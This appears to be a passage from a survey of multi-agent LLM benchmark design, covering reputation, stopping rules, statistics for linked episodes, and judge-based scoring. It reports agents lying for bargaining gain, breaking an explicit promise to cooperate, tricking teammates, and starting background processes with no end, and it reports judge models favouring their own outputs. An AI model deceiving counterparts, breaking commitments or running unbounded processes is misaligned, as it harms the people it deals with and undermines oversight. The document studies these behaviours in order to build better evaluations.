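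Jung and colleagues describe this history as totals of past moves, although their prompt template lists the moves round by round for each unnamed partner. The list might let an agent recognize a partner that always defects in round ten, which it couldn't do from a total. Designers can check whether agents recognize partners by asking them to match the current partner to one of the past lists. With four possible partners, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

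When counterparts are anonymous, a benchmark can test only how an agent responds within a match and how much it trusts the group as a whole. The agent cannot reward loyalty, avoid being cheated twice by the same partner or repair a damaged relationship. In the chair sale, a buyer deceived by one seller could only become warier of all sellers, including honest ones.

Some agents in *SODE* had instructions to keep cooperating and to forgive. When two of the five agents had these instructions, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more often if they were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and about 10 points less often if they were ordinary instruction-tuned models. The rise may be simple reciprocity, since half the partners of each of the other three were now forgiving. It can't come from agents remembering who was kind to them in an earlier episode.

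A separate part of *SODE* shows agents a stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, before they play one round. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Because the researchers made up the scores and no later round followed, the test measures how agents react to a reputation, but not how they earn one or deal with its consequences.

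#### Reputations that agents earn

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents build their own records. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four social dilemmas under several arrangements. Where partners changed, each agent had a number so that others could trace its past actions. The scores below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

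| Arrangement | What an agent sees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One round | No history | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The last three rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic | A new partner each round, with that partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended | The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |

Reputation helped, but much less than meeting the same partner again. The extended version had a lower average than the basic one in all four games, with most of the difference coming from the trust game. In theory, the extended version should work better because it shows why somebody defected. For example, it can show that a seller who looks unfriendly in the basic record was refusing to deal with a known cheat. In the reputation games, models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had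 no history.

Tewolde and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that shorter memory windows were associated with better results. They varied the window only in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection pays 1 point and mutual cooperation pays 2. With windows of two, three and four rounds, the average payoff was 1.49, 1.41 and 1.42 under basic reputation and 1.54, 1.36 and 1.41 under extended reputation. The two-round window did best in both cases, which is some evidence that very short windows help, but payoffs did not fall steadily as the window grew, since four rounds did no worse than three. When partners stayed the same, window length made little difference.

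Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues. The prisoner's dilemma may also understate the effect, since five of the seven models in *The Memory Curse* almost always cooperated in that game at every memory window from 1 to 80 rounds. Designers still shouldn't choose a window just because it produces the most cooperation. With a two-round window, a player who cheats can clear its record by cooperating for two rounds, so the benchmark tests reputation only weakly.

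### The chain as the unit of analysis

Memory makes a benchmark more expensive because linked episodes are not independent. If the seller's lie in the first month spoils the next four sales, those four low scores reflect one event. Researchers can independently repeat only the whole series of linked episodes, called a chain.

Suppose a benchmark runs m chains of n episodes each, and any two scores from the same chain have a correlation of ρ. The episodes then carry about as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

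mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10 chains of 40 episodes and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 episodes are worth about 45 independent episodes. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.3, three times the 0.1 expected from 400 independent episodes. Making the chains longer barely helps, because 10 chains can never be worth more than 10/0.2 = 50 independent episodes. Fifty chains of eight episodes also take 400 episodes and are worth about 167, but they can't show what happens in the fortieth meeting.

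For a simple analysis, researchers can average the scores within each chain and treat those averages as the data. For a trend, they can calculate the slope in each chain and then average the slopes. Comparisons between memory settings are more precise if both use the same scenarios in the same order. Huang and Xiao resampled neighboring generations of their Mafia games in blocks to allow for links between them. Their main results held, but the intervals for the largest groups widened by 17–32%.

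Longer memory can also make runs differ more. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the public goods game averaged 82.6% with two rounds of history, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three runs. With 80 rounds of history, it averaged 45.8%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. With only three runs, the standard error of the second average is about 14 points, even though each run could last 500 rounds. Chance events early in a run can apparently affect all of it, and measuring how often that happens requires more runs.

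Public reputations enlarge the unit of observation further. If ten sellers and ten buyers can all read one another's records, one seller's lie can affect everyone's later sales, so the whole market counts as one observation. A second observation requires a new market in which every record starts empty.

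## Stopping rules: when an episode ends

In the monthly chair sales, a seller has reason to stay honest and protect their reputation only while they expect more sales. If they know the fifth sale is the last, they can invent a rival buyer that month without hurting later sales. The stopping rule can therefore change agents' behavior well before the episode ends. It also determines which episodes get a result.

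### Types of ending

| Ending | Example from the chair sale | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both confirm the same price | Defining agreement in a group |
| A participant leaves | The buyer declines and walks out | Telling a sensible exit from giving up |
| Fixed number of rounds | The two trade exactly five times | Behavior can change in the last round |
| Random draw | Each sale has a 90% chance of leading to another | Episodes differ in length by luck |
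| Cap on turns, tokens or time | The harness stops the sale after 20 turns | An unfinished episode has no natural outcome |
| Stall detector | The harness stops the sale when neither offer has changed for six turns | Mistaking firmness for a stall |
| Decision by a judge or a vote | A model reads every turn and rules that the talks have failed | Each check is another chance to stop wrongly |

Most benchmarks combine several of these. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues list five endings: the tested agent accepts, the tested agent rejects, the counterpart accepts, the counterpart walks away, or the rounds run out. Three of these produce no deal, so you can't tell who ended the talks from a log that stores only the price.

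An episode can also end because an agent breaks the rules. In a freight negotiation from *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a model made three illegal attempts in a row to accept an offer, and the negotiation ended in a forfeit. Counting that episode as an ordinary failure to agree would confuse a failure to follow the interface's rules with a failure to bargain.

Agreement between two traders is easy to detect, but members of a group can happen to give the same answer and then change their minds. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues that a protocol therefore needs a definition of stable agreement. A simple definition requires the same answer in two consecutive rounds. The groups in that study converged in 2.0 to 2.3 rounds on two easier question sets but needed 4.1 on contest mathematics, so a low limit on rounds would do the most harm on hard problems.

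*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes stall detectors that look for a repeated action within a window of recent steps, or for a state that stays unchanged for a set number of steps. Repeated actions are an unreliable sign of a stall in a negotiation, because a seller who says "$84" three times may be holding firm while the buyer moves from $76 to $80. The detector should therefore act only when both offers have stopped changing. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found real deadlocks in which buyers kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Continuing to press isn't always a mistake, though, since a stated minimum can be a bluff.

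A judge that checks every turn needs to be very accurate. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly ending a healthy negotiation at each check, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly end about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) of healthy negotiations that would have lasted 20 turns.

### What the participants know about the end

A stopping rule and what participants are told about it are separate settings. The harness might always stop after ten rounds, while the prompt states that number, gives a chance of continuing or doesn't mention when the episode ends. The software used in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) sets the number of rounds or the stopping rule in a configuration file and produces the prompt from a separate template. Publishing both the file and the template lets readers check whether they match.

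*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether agents see the remaining time. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words per minute. Pairs that were told the limit only at the start reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, compared with 97 of 300 for pairs that also saw the remaining time at every turn.

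First offers were worth almost the same whether or not agents could see the time. But for offers of the same value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high when agents could see it.

With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, 98–100% of negotiations ended in a deal. The pairs that knew only the total time took 6.7 turns on average, so most of them had enough turns to reach a deal, since the same model could do so in five. Their 4% deal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well they bargain. The prompts disclosed the speaking pace, so the agents could have estimated the time from the transcript, but they apparently didn't do so reliably. Repeating the original limit at every turn did not consistently help, and the effects varied between models.

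Some studies hide the end on purpose. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every match lasts 30 rounds, but the prompt mentions only "a good chance" of another round. This keeps records equal in length without announcing the last round. But the prompt gives no number for that chance, so readers can't compare it with the probability at which theory allows cooperation. Papers can also misdescribe the horizon by mistake, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that did.

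### The last round in theory

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether players know when the game ends. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. So in a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose both players know there are ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so both defect in it. Because they will do so whatever happens in round nine, cooperating in round nine brings no later reward, so both defect there too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it leads both players to defect in every round, for any known number of rounds, provided each expects the other to reason the same way.

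Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability d. Both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A player who defects now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or

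d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, which is only two at this threshold. In theory, players can therefore sustain cooperation in a game that lasts two rounds on average, but not in one that they all know will last exactly a hundred.

Above the threshold, rational players can cooperate but don't have to. Always defecting is still the best reply to a player who always defects, whatever the value of d, so a model that defects at d = 0.9 hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The cooperation rate above the threshold is therefore not a measure of rationality.

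### How models respond to an announced end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to 0% in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% in every round. People typically cooperate in 10–20% of final rounds.

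Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the announced end, but it didn't follow backward induction to its conclusion. This need not be a failure of reasoning, because the frontier models in the study played against scripts, including tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, the best play against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 3 + 5 = 8 points in the last two rounds. Defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6.

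Much of the fall in Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation from round one to round ten may be retaliation against hostile scripts, since it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. The change from round nine to round ten is therefore better evidence of an end effect than the cooperation rate in round ten. Each frontier model played each script only once per game, so small differences between models mean little.

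Jung and colleagues record the round in which each player first defects, and assign 11 if nobody defects in a ten-round match. People tend to first defect earlier as they gain experience. The measure distinguishes a player who defects only at the end from one who gives up on cooperation early, even if their averages over all ten rounds are similar.

### How models respond to a chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and varied the chance that a match would end after any given round. Models and classic scripted strategies played each other, and those that scored well got more copies in the next phase.

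| Chance of ending | Chance of continuing (d) | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When d fell below the 0.5 threshold, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, while GPT-4o-mini's rose. The rise may not be a reaction to the shorter horizon. When d is 0.25, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, and GPT-4o-mini may simply tend to open by cooperating. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed during the 75% tournament. GPT-4o-mini died out after two phases, and Gemini then met mostly copies of itself and one script that opens by defecting.

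The matches also had a cap of 30 rounds, which about 4.7% of them reached when the chance of ending after each round was 10%. In theory, players who know about such a cap can reason backward from it as they would from an announced last round. Designers who want an open-ended game should keep the cap out of the prompt and set it high enough that matches rarely reach it.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared episodes of announced length with episodes that ended at random but had the same expected length. It tested six models using the setup of an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó ran with people in 2005. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

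| What players know | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| No chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The payoffs in this experiment were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the threshold is (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. People, unlike the models, cooperated more as the chance of continuing rose from 0.5, just below the threshold, to 0.75.

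The first two rows describe the same game, since a 0% chance of continuing means exactly one round. People treated them almost alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions gave a 0% chance of continuing as when they announced one round. Almost all of that gap comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 25.0% to 62.5%. The other four models averaged 8.6% with one announced round and 9.4% with a 0% chance of continuing. All six are now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat and shows whether a model is reacting to the wording or to the incentives.

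Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the same distinction in a public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players decided how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known length. But at every sampling temperature except one, it kept contributing about as much in an explicitly labeled last round, which suggests it wasn't reasoning back from the end.

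The smaller models did neither. Teo notes that stronger models may be able to reason backward, which fits Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change in round ten.

A higher chance of continuing may not produce more cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that the chance of continuing made little difference when partners stayed the same. In the tournaments, Gemini's cooperation changed far more between continuation probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 than between 0.90 and 0.75.

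Random endings also make match lengths vary widely. With d = 0.9, matches average 10 rounds with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so one model can get much longer matches than another by luck. Drawing the lengths in advance and using the same list for every model removes this difference. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) instead tells agents that some games have an infinite horizon but cuts those games to the length of its finite ones, so that both kinds produce the same amount of data.

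### How a turn cap can reorder models

A turn cap can change a ranking even if it doesn't affect behavior. Suppose agent A settles 10% of its open negotiations in each of the first six turns and none afterward, while agent B settles 5% in every turn. After t turns, B has settled 1 − 0.95ᵗ of its episodes. A has settled 1 − 0.9ᵗ up to turn six and then stays at 47%, so B overtakes it at turn 13.

| Cap | A settled | B settled |
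|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 41% | 23% |
| 10 turns | 47% | 40% |
| 13 turns | 47% | 49% |
| 20 turns | 47% | 64% |
| 40 turns | 47% | 87% |

With a cap of ten turns, A's settlement rate is seven percentage points higher than B's. With a cap of 20, the limit SOTOPIA uses, B leads by 17 points. Each ranking is correct for its cap, so A may be the better choice when a customer will hang up after ten turns, and B when the negotiation can run much longer. Reporting either result as "the settlement rate", without the cap, hides the fact that the ranking depends on it.

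*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports results for runs of three lengths. Ten copies of a model had to exchange pieces of information to complete tasks, and they lost nothing by sharing. The table shows how many tasks the group completed at each length.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 215.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0 | 132.0 | 190.2 |
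| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 75.2 | 122.6 |
| o3-mini | 54.8 | 102.8 | 154.6 |
| Program that always cooperates | 100.0 | 204.0 | 314.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Claude Sonnet 4 at 10 rounds, trails it at 20 and leads again at 30. Only the gap at 20 rounds is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty, so the second reversal may be due to chance. GPT-5-mini leads o3-mini at 10 rounds but trails it at 20 and 30. The broader order is more stable, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-4.1-mini last at every length.

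The 10-round and 30-round runs were separate, and the prompt showed both the current round and the total, so the agents may have behaved differently from the start because they expected a longer or shorter run. Comparing scores from the 30-round runs after round 10 with scores from the 10-round runs would show how much of the difference comes from that expectation.

### Cut-off episodes and completion curves

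When the harness stops a chair sale at turn 20, the two sides may be at $79 and $80, or at $60 and $95. The basic scoring rule gives both episodes 0, the same score as an episode in which the buyer sensibly walked away. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, one model acting as a shipper made five offers, rising from $2,800 to $2,975, before the other side rejected the last one at the final turn. We can't tell from the record whether more turns would have led to a deal or only to more small concessions that never reached an acceptable price.

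Cut-off episodes therefore need their own category. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer used one in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), in a game where 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on the same number. A game ended when at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Of 600 games without hostile agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Most failures were timeouts, and few groups stopped on a wrong or disputed number. A single failure rate would have combined these two problems, which need different remedies.

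Both models in the study were small. Qwen3-8B reached valid agreement in 15.8% of games and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%. Removing a warning about possible hostile agents raised Qwen3-14B's rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved its time to agreement, even though neither version had any hostile agents.

The voting rule also gave hostile agents some control over when the game ended. In a group of eight honest and four hostile agents, stopping takes eight votes. If the hostile agents always vote to continue, one honest agent that doesn't vote to stop can keep the game going until the cap.

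A completion curve shows more than the final count because it plots the share of episodes that have ended in a deal by each turn. Ideally, a second line shows the share that ended because somebody left, and the remaining episodes are still open. If the deal curve has been flat for several turns, as A's is after turn six, a longer cap would probably add few deals. If it is still rising at the cap, as B's is at turn 20, the score depends heavily on the cap the designers chose.

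Designers can calculate the result for any shorter turn limit from one set of long runs, as long as the agents don't know the limit. If agents know they have 20 turns, the first ten aren't a fair substitute for a ten-turn test, because agents with a nearer deadline might have conceded sooner.

The calculation is harder when episodes are cut off at different times. Suppose 40 of 100 negotiations settle by turn five and a spending limit ends another 20 at that point. Of the 40 that continue, 10 settle by turn ten. Without the spending limit, between 50% and 70% would have settled by turn ten, depending on how the 20 unfinished negotiations turned out. If those 20 were like the 40 that continued, a quarter of them would have settled, for a total of 55%. That assumption is doubtful because long-winded negotiations reach the spending limit first and may also be the ones going badly, so it is safer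 to report the range of 50–70%.

### Stopping too early or not at all

Agents often misjudge when to stop. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 types of failure, including ending too early and failing to recognize the end. The paper's counts, as summarized in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), come from more than 1,600 annotated records of seven systems. Repeating a step was the most common failure, at 15.7%, and not recognizing the end was third, at 12.4%.

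Stopping too early is harder to notice because the transcript looks finished. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies premature consensus as a source of failure alongside wrong reasoning, and the picture-matching players who used fewer than four of their 16 turns had a similar problem. Designers can test for it by resuming a sample of finished episodes and requiring a few more turns. If accuracy rises, say from 60% to 75%, the agents had been stopping too soon.

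At the other extreme, some agents would continue indefinitely if nothing capped the episode. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), deployed agents with access to email and chat fell into costly conversational loops. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them.

Sometimes an episode fails to end because of a fault in the software around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 places where an endless loop could occur, though this count doesn't measure how often agents get stuck in use. In one pattern, the program asks the model for a reply, fails to read it, adds a correction to the prompt and tries again, with no limit on attempts. A benchmark harness that retries unreadable replies can have the same fault, so it should count and limit those retries separately from conversation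 turns.

A cap on cost prevents endless episodes but favors brief agents. If agent B's messages are twice as long as agent A's, a token limit that allows A 20 turns allows B only 10. A then leads 47% to 40%, although B would lead 64% to 47% if both had 20 turns. This result is fair for a benchmark meant to measure what an agent achieves for a given price, but not for one meant to measure negotiating skill.

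Longer episodes also require disproportionately more computation, because the model processes the conversation again at every turn. With messages of 100 tokens each, the agents process about 19,000 tokens of history over 20 turns and about 78,000 over 40, roughly four times as many. Designers who can't run every episode for 40 turns can run a random sample to that length and use it to estimate how many of the cut-off episodes would have finished.

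## Scoring the outcome and the conduct

When an episode ends, the harness applies a scoring rule to turn the full trajectory into a number. In the first monthly chair sale, one seller invented a rival buyer and got $88, while the honest seller settled at $80.

| Scoring rule | Seller who invented a rival | Honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a deal? | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the surplus | 0.9 | 0.5 |
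| False statements of fact | 1 | 0 |

The sellers tie under the first rule, the liar scores higher under the second, and the honest seller scores higher under the third. Because the result depends on the rule, designers who publish only one row are choosing what counts as good selling.

### Final states, recorded events and ratings

The simplest scores come from the final state. In *PieArena*, each negotiator ends by writing the agreed terms in a fixed format. Software checks that the two versions match and converts the terms into payoffs. This kind of scoring is easy to run and repeat, but outcome scores are hard to interpret without a reference point, such as whether a deal was possible or, in a game of Mafia, how often a random vote would have picked a mafia member. Outcome scores also don't measure how the agents reached the result.

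Checks on recorded events fill part of that gap. He et al. use them in Chameleon, a game in which the Citizens share a secret word and the Chameleon has to hide not knowing it. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the group discusses who the Chameleon is. Software can search the messages for the secret word. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never used the word as a clue, but as Citizens they named it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively, usually while explaining why somebody's clue fitted. Chameleons who were caught guessed the word 63% of the time when it had been named and 15% of the time when it hadn't. The win rate alone would not show where the Citizens went wrong. The prompt didn't warn them that the Chameleon could read the discussion, so the instructions may have caused part of the failure.

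Some qualities, such as whether a conversation damaged a friendship, can't be scored by looking for a specific event. Designers instead have people or, much more often, a model rate them.

### SOTOPIA's seven dimensions

SOTOPIA's judge rates each agent on seven dimensions. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the judge by having crowd workers rate 200 episodes with the same questions. The last two columns show the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect.

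| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term gains | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or the agent's reputation improved | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behavior that fits the character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
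| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent kept its secrets | 0.22 | Not reported |

The human raters agreed only moderately, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.503 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people more often than lower ones, and was particularly lenient on secrets and social rules, the two dimensions closest to misconduct. Its ratings on these dimensions also correlated weakly with human ratings, perhaps partly because most agents scored close to 0 on both, which left little variation.

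Many later studies average the seven dimensions into an overall score, so an agent that breaks every social rule to reach its goal can end up with the same average as one that behaves well and fails. Breaking every rule lowers one dimension by 10 points, and complete success rather than total failure raises another by 10.

### What newer judges get right and wrong

Judges are now much better models, but they still have some of the same weaknesses. He and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B apply SOTOPIA's dimensions to all 4,588 episodes of their game tournament. When two players in an episode had different results, the judge gave the more successful player the better overall score 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. With goal completion excluded from the overall score, this fell to 81.0%. The judge could see the results in the transcript, so this is weak evidence that it can recognize skilled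 play. Every model averaged 0.0 on social rules because the judge did not count deception within a game as a violation, so that score does not measure how much the models lied.

Changing the judge can change the scores considerably. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), *SOTOPIA* dialogues from the same trained agent received an average goal score of 5.61 from DeepSeek-v4-pro, 5.25 from GLM-5.2 and 4.19 from Kimi K2.6. All three judges ranked that agent's training method first for goal completion but disagreed about the lower ranks. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) likewise found that its method beat the main alternative under three judges, although the absolute scores varied. Readers can put some trust in a clear lead under several judges, but comparing a 5.6 from one paper with a 4.2 from another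 is unreliable.

Agreement between judges also doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts, each pair having one version with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullets) and one in plain prose. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges preferred it more often than they did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The sample is small and the texts weren't negotiations, but a seller that formats its offers as lists might gain from the same bias.

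#### Judges that prefer their own work

A benchmark's judge is often one of the models under test, or a closely related model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured the resulting bias using only requirements that an answer had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

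On programming tasks, where tests determine what is correct, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so the ratio compares two small error rates, but most of the other judges also clearly favored their own outputs. On a set of instruction-following tasks, only two of the 12 judges had a clear bias. In medical conversations, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points, although some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, scored their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria about accuracy, which is a problem for social benchmarks. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

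Hiding the models' names doesn't stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even without names. Showing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. The judges seem to favor answers written in their own style, whether or not the names are shown.

Self-preference isn't universal, though. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues with those of three trained people and found no strong sign of it. Designers need to check for it with their own judge and episodes. The safest arrangement is to keep the tested models off the judging panel and have people rate a sample of episodes that includes every tested model.

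### Group success and individual contribution

A team's result is a single score, so it can't show what each agent contributed. Shu and colleagues address this in *AgentWorld*, released in September 2026. It has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, each for 3 to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places. Agents take turns to make one move or send one message, with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds, and a program checks the final state of the game. Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks, 52.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. None of these was a leading model by late 2026.

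In other runs with Gemini 3 Flash, teams that couldn't communicate succeeded 22.9% of the time, and one agent holding every role and item succeeded 28.6% of the time. Teams succeeded 60.0% of the time when one agent could read all messages and coordinate the others. These figures look like fractions of a 35-task subset, on which the ordinary team scored 54.3%, so the benefit of the coordinator may be smaller than it appears.

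#### Tracing the useful actions

To measure how much of a team's effort helped, Shu and colleagues calculate Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE). A judge, GPT-4.1, first identifies the actions that directly completed the task. It then works backward one round at a time, picking out any action that enabled one already on the list. If C is the final set of contributing actions and T is the set of all actions by all agents, then

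CCE = |C| / |T|

and a failed task scores 0. In the first task, a wizard needs a magic staff. The final action is making the staff, which takes a bead and five sticks. The woodworker's stick-making therefore counts, and so does the lumberjack's delivery of the logs. In one successful run, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, for a CCE of 44.4%.

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.320 over all tasks. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success, but much of the low average comes from failed tasks, which score zero. On the tasks it completed, Gemini averaged 0.609 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.653. Claude may have scored higher only because it completed easier tasks. Reporting the success rate separately from the CCE of successful runs would avoid mixing the two.

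The same method scores each agent by dividing its number of contributing actions by its total number of actions. This measures efficiency, not the size of the contribution. If standing still didn't count as an action, an agent that made one useful move and then stood still would score 1, while a teammate with ten useful moves out of twenty would score 0.5. The agent's share of all the contributing actions is a better guide to who did the work, though it can still miss useful effort, such as searching a forest and finding no logs.

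Judges give fairly stable answers when asked whether one action enabled another, which is a narrower question than how well a team collaborated. A human annotator agreed with 69 of 84 of the judge's decisions (82%), and three different judges ranked the four models in the same order. Claude Haiku's CCE fell from 0.294 to 0.241 when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, so this comparison showed no sign of a judge favoring a model from its own family. But CCE doesn't measure good conduct, since an agent that tricks a teammate into handing over the logs gets credit for the trick.

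### What agents do, reason and say

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such problems by scoring three kinds of evidence separately. The benchmark has 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Fixed rules score the players' actions and payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 rates the players' stated reasons for their decisions, and a model judge sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as a promise, a threat or a concession.

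In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking played against GPT-5.1, and both knew when the game would end. Kimi's scores run from 0 to 100.

| Rounds | Cooperative behavior | Concern for both players in its reasoning | Self-interest in its reasoning | Cooperative tone | Strength of its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
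| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

By the ninth round, Kimi's stated reasons had turned toward self-interest, and its messages, though still friendly, committed it to less and less. Its play up to then, viewed alone, would have made it look like a reliable partner.

Defecting in a known last round is ordinary strategy, so the final move alone is poor evidence of bad faith. The player's earlier statements are better evidence. In another of the games reported by Xie and colleagues, an agent promised in round nine to cooperate to the end and then defected in round ten, and both the promise and the defection are on record.

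The three kinds of evidence can also disagree when there are no signs of deceit. In the hardest games, which involve private information, GPT-5 pro scored 82.2 for behavior and 92.0 for reasoning but only 66.8 for communication. People scored 80.7 for behavior, 77.5 for reasoning and 84.7 for communication. Xie and colleagues found the same gap in other reasoning models, which seem to reason through the situation but communicate too little to their partners. The size of the gap should be interpreted cautiously because each score has its own criteria, so a point for reasoning isn't equivalent to a point for communication.

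An agent's stated reasons also may not be the real causes of its decisions. Xie and colleagues accept this and treat the reasons as something a supervisor could read and compare with the agent's actions. Three experts who rated 200 episodes largely agreed with the judges. This supports the ratings of what agents wrote, but it can't show that the stated reasons caused the decisions.

### When deception pays

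In many hidden-role games, a player on the secret side has to deceive the others to win. The chair sale doesn't require deception, but a seller with a private limit can still profit from a lie. Suppose seller A never lies and averages 0.6 of the surplus. Seller B invents a rival buyer in half of its episodes, averaging 0.8 in those and 0.4 in the rest, so it also averages 0.6. Their outcome scores are identical, but A is the better bargainer if B's 0.4 is typical of how it would do without lying.

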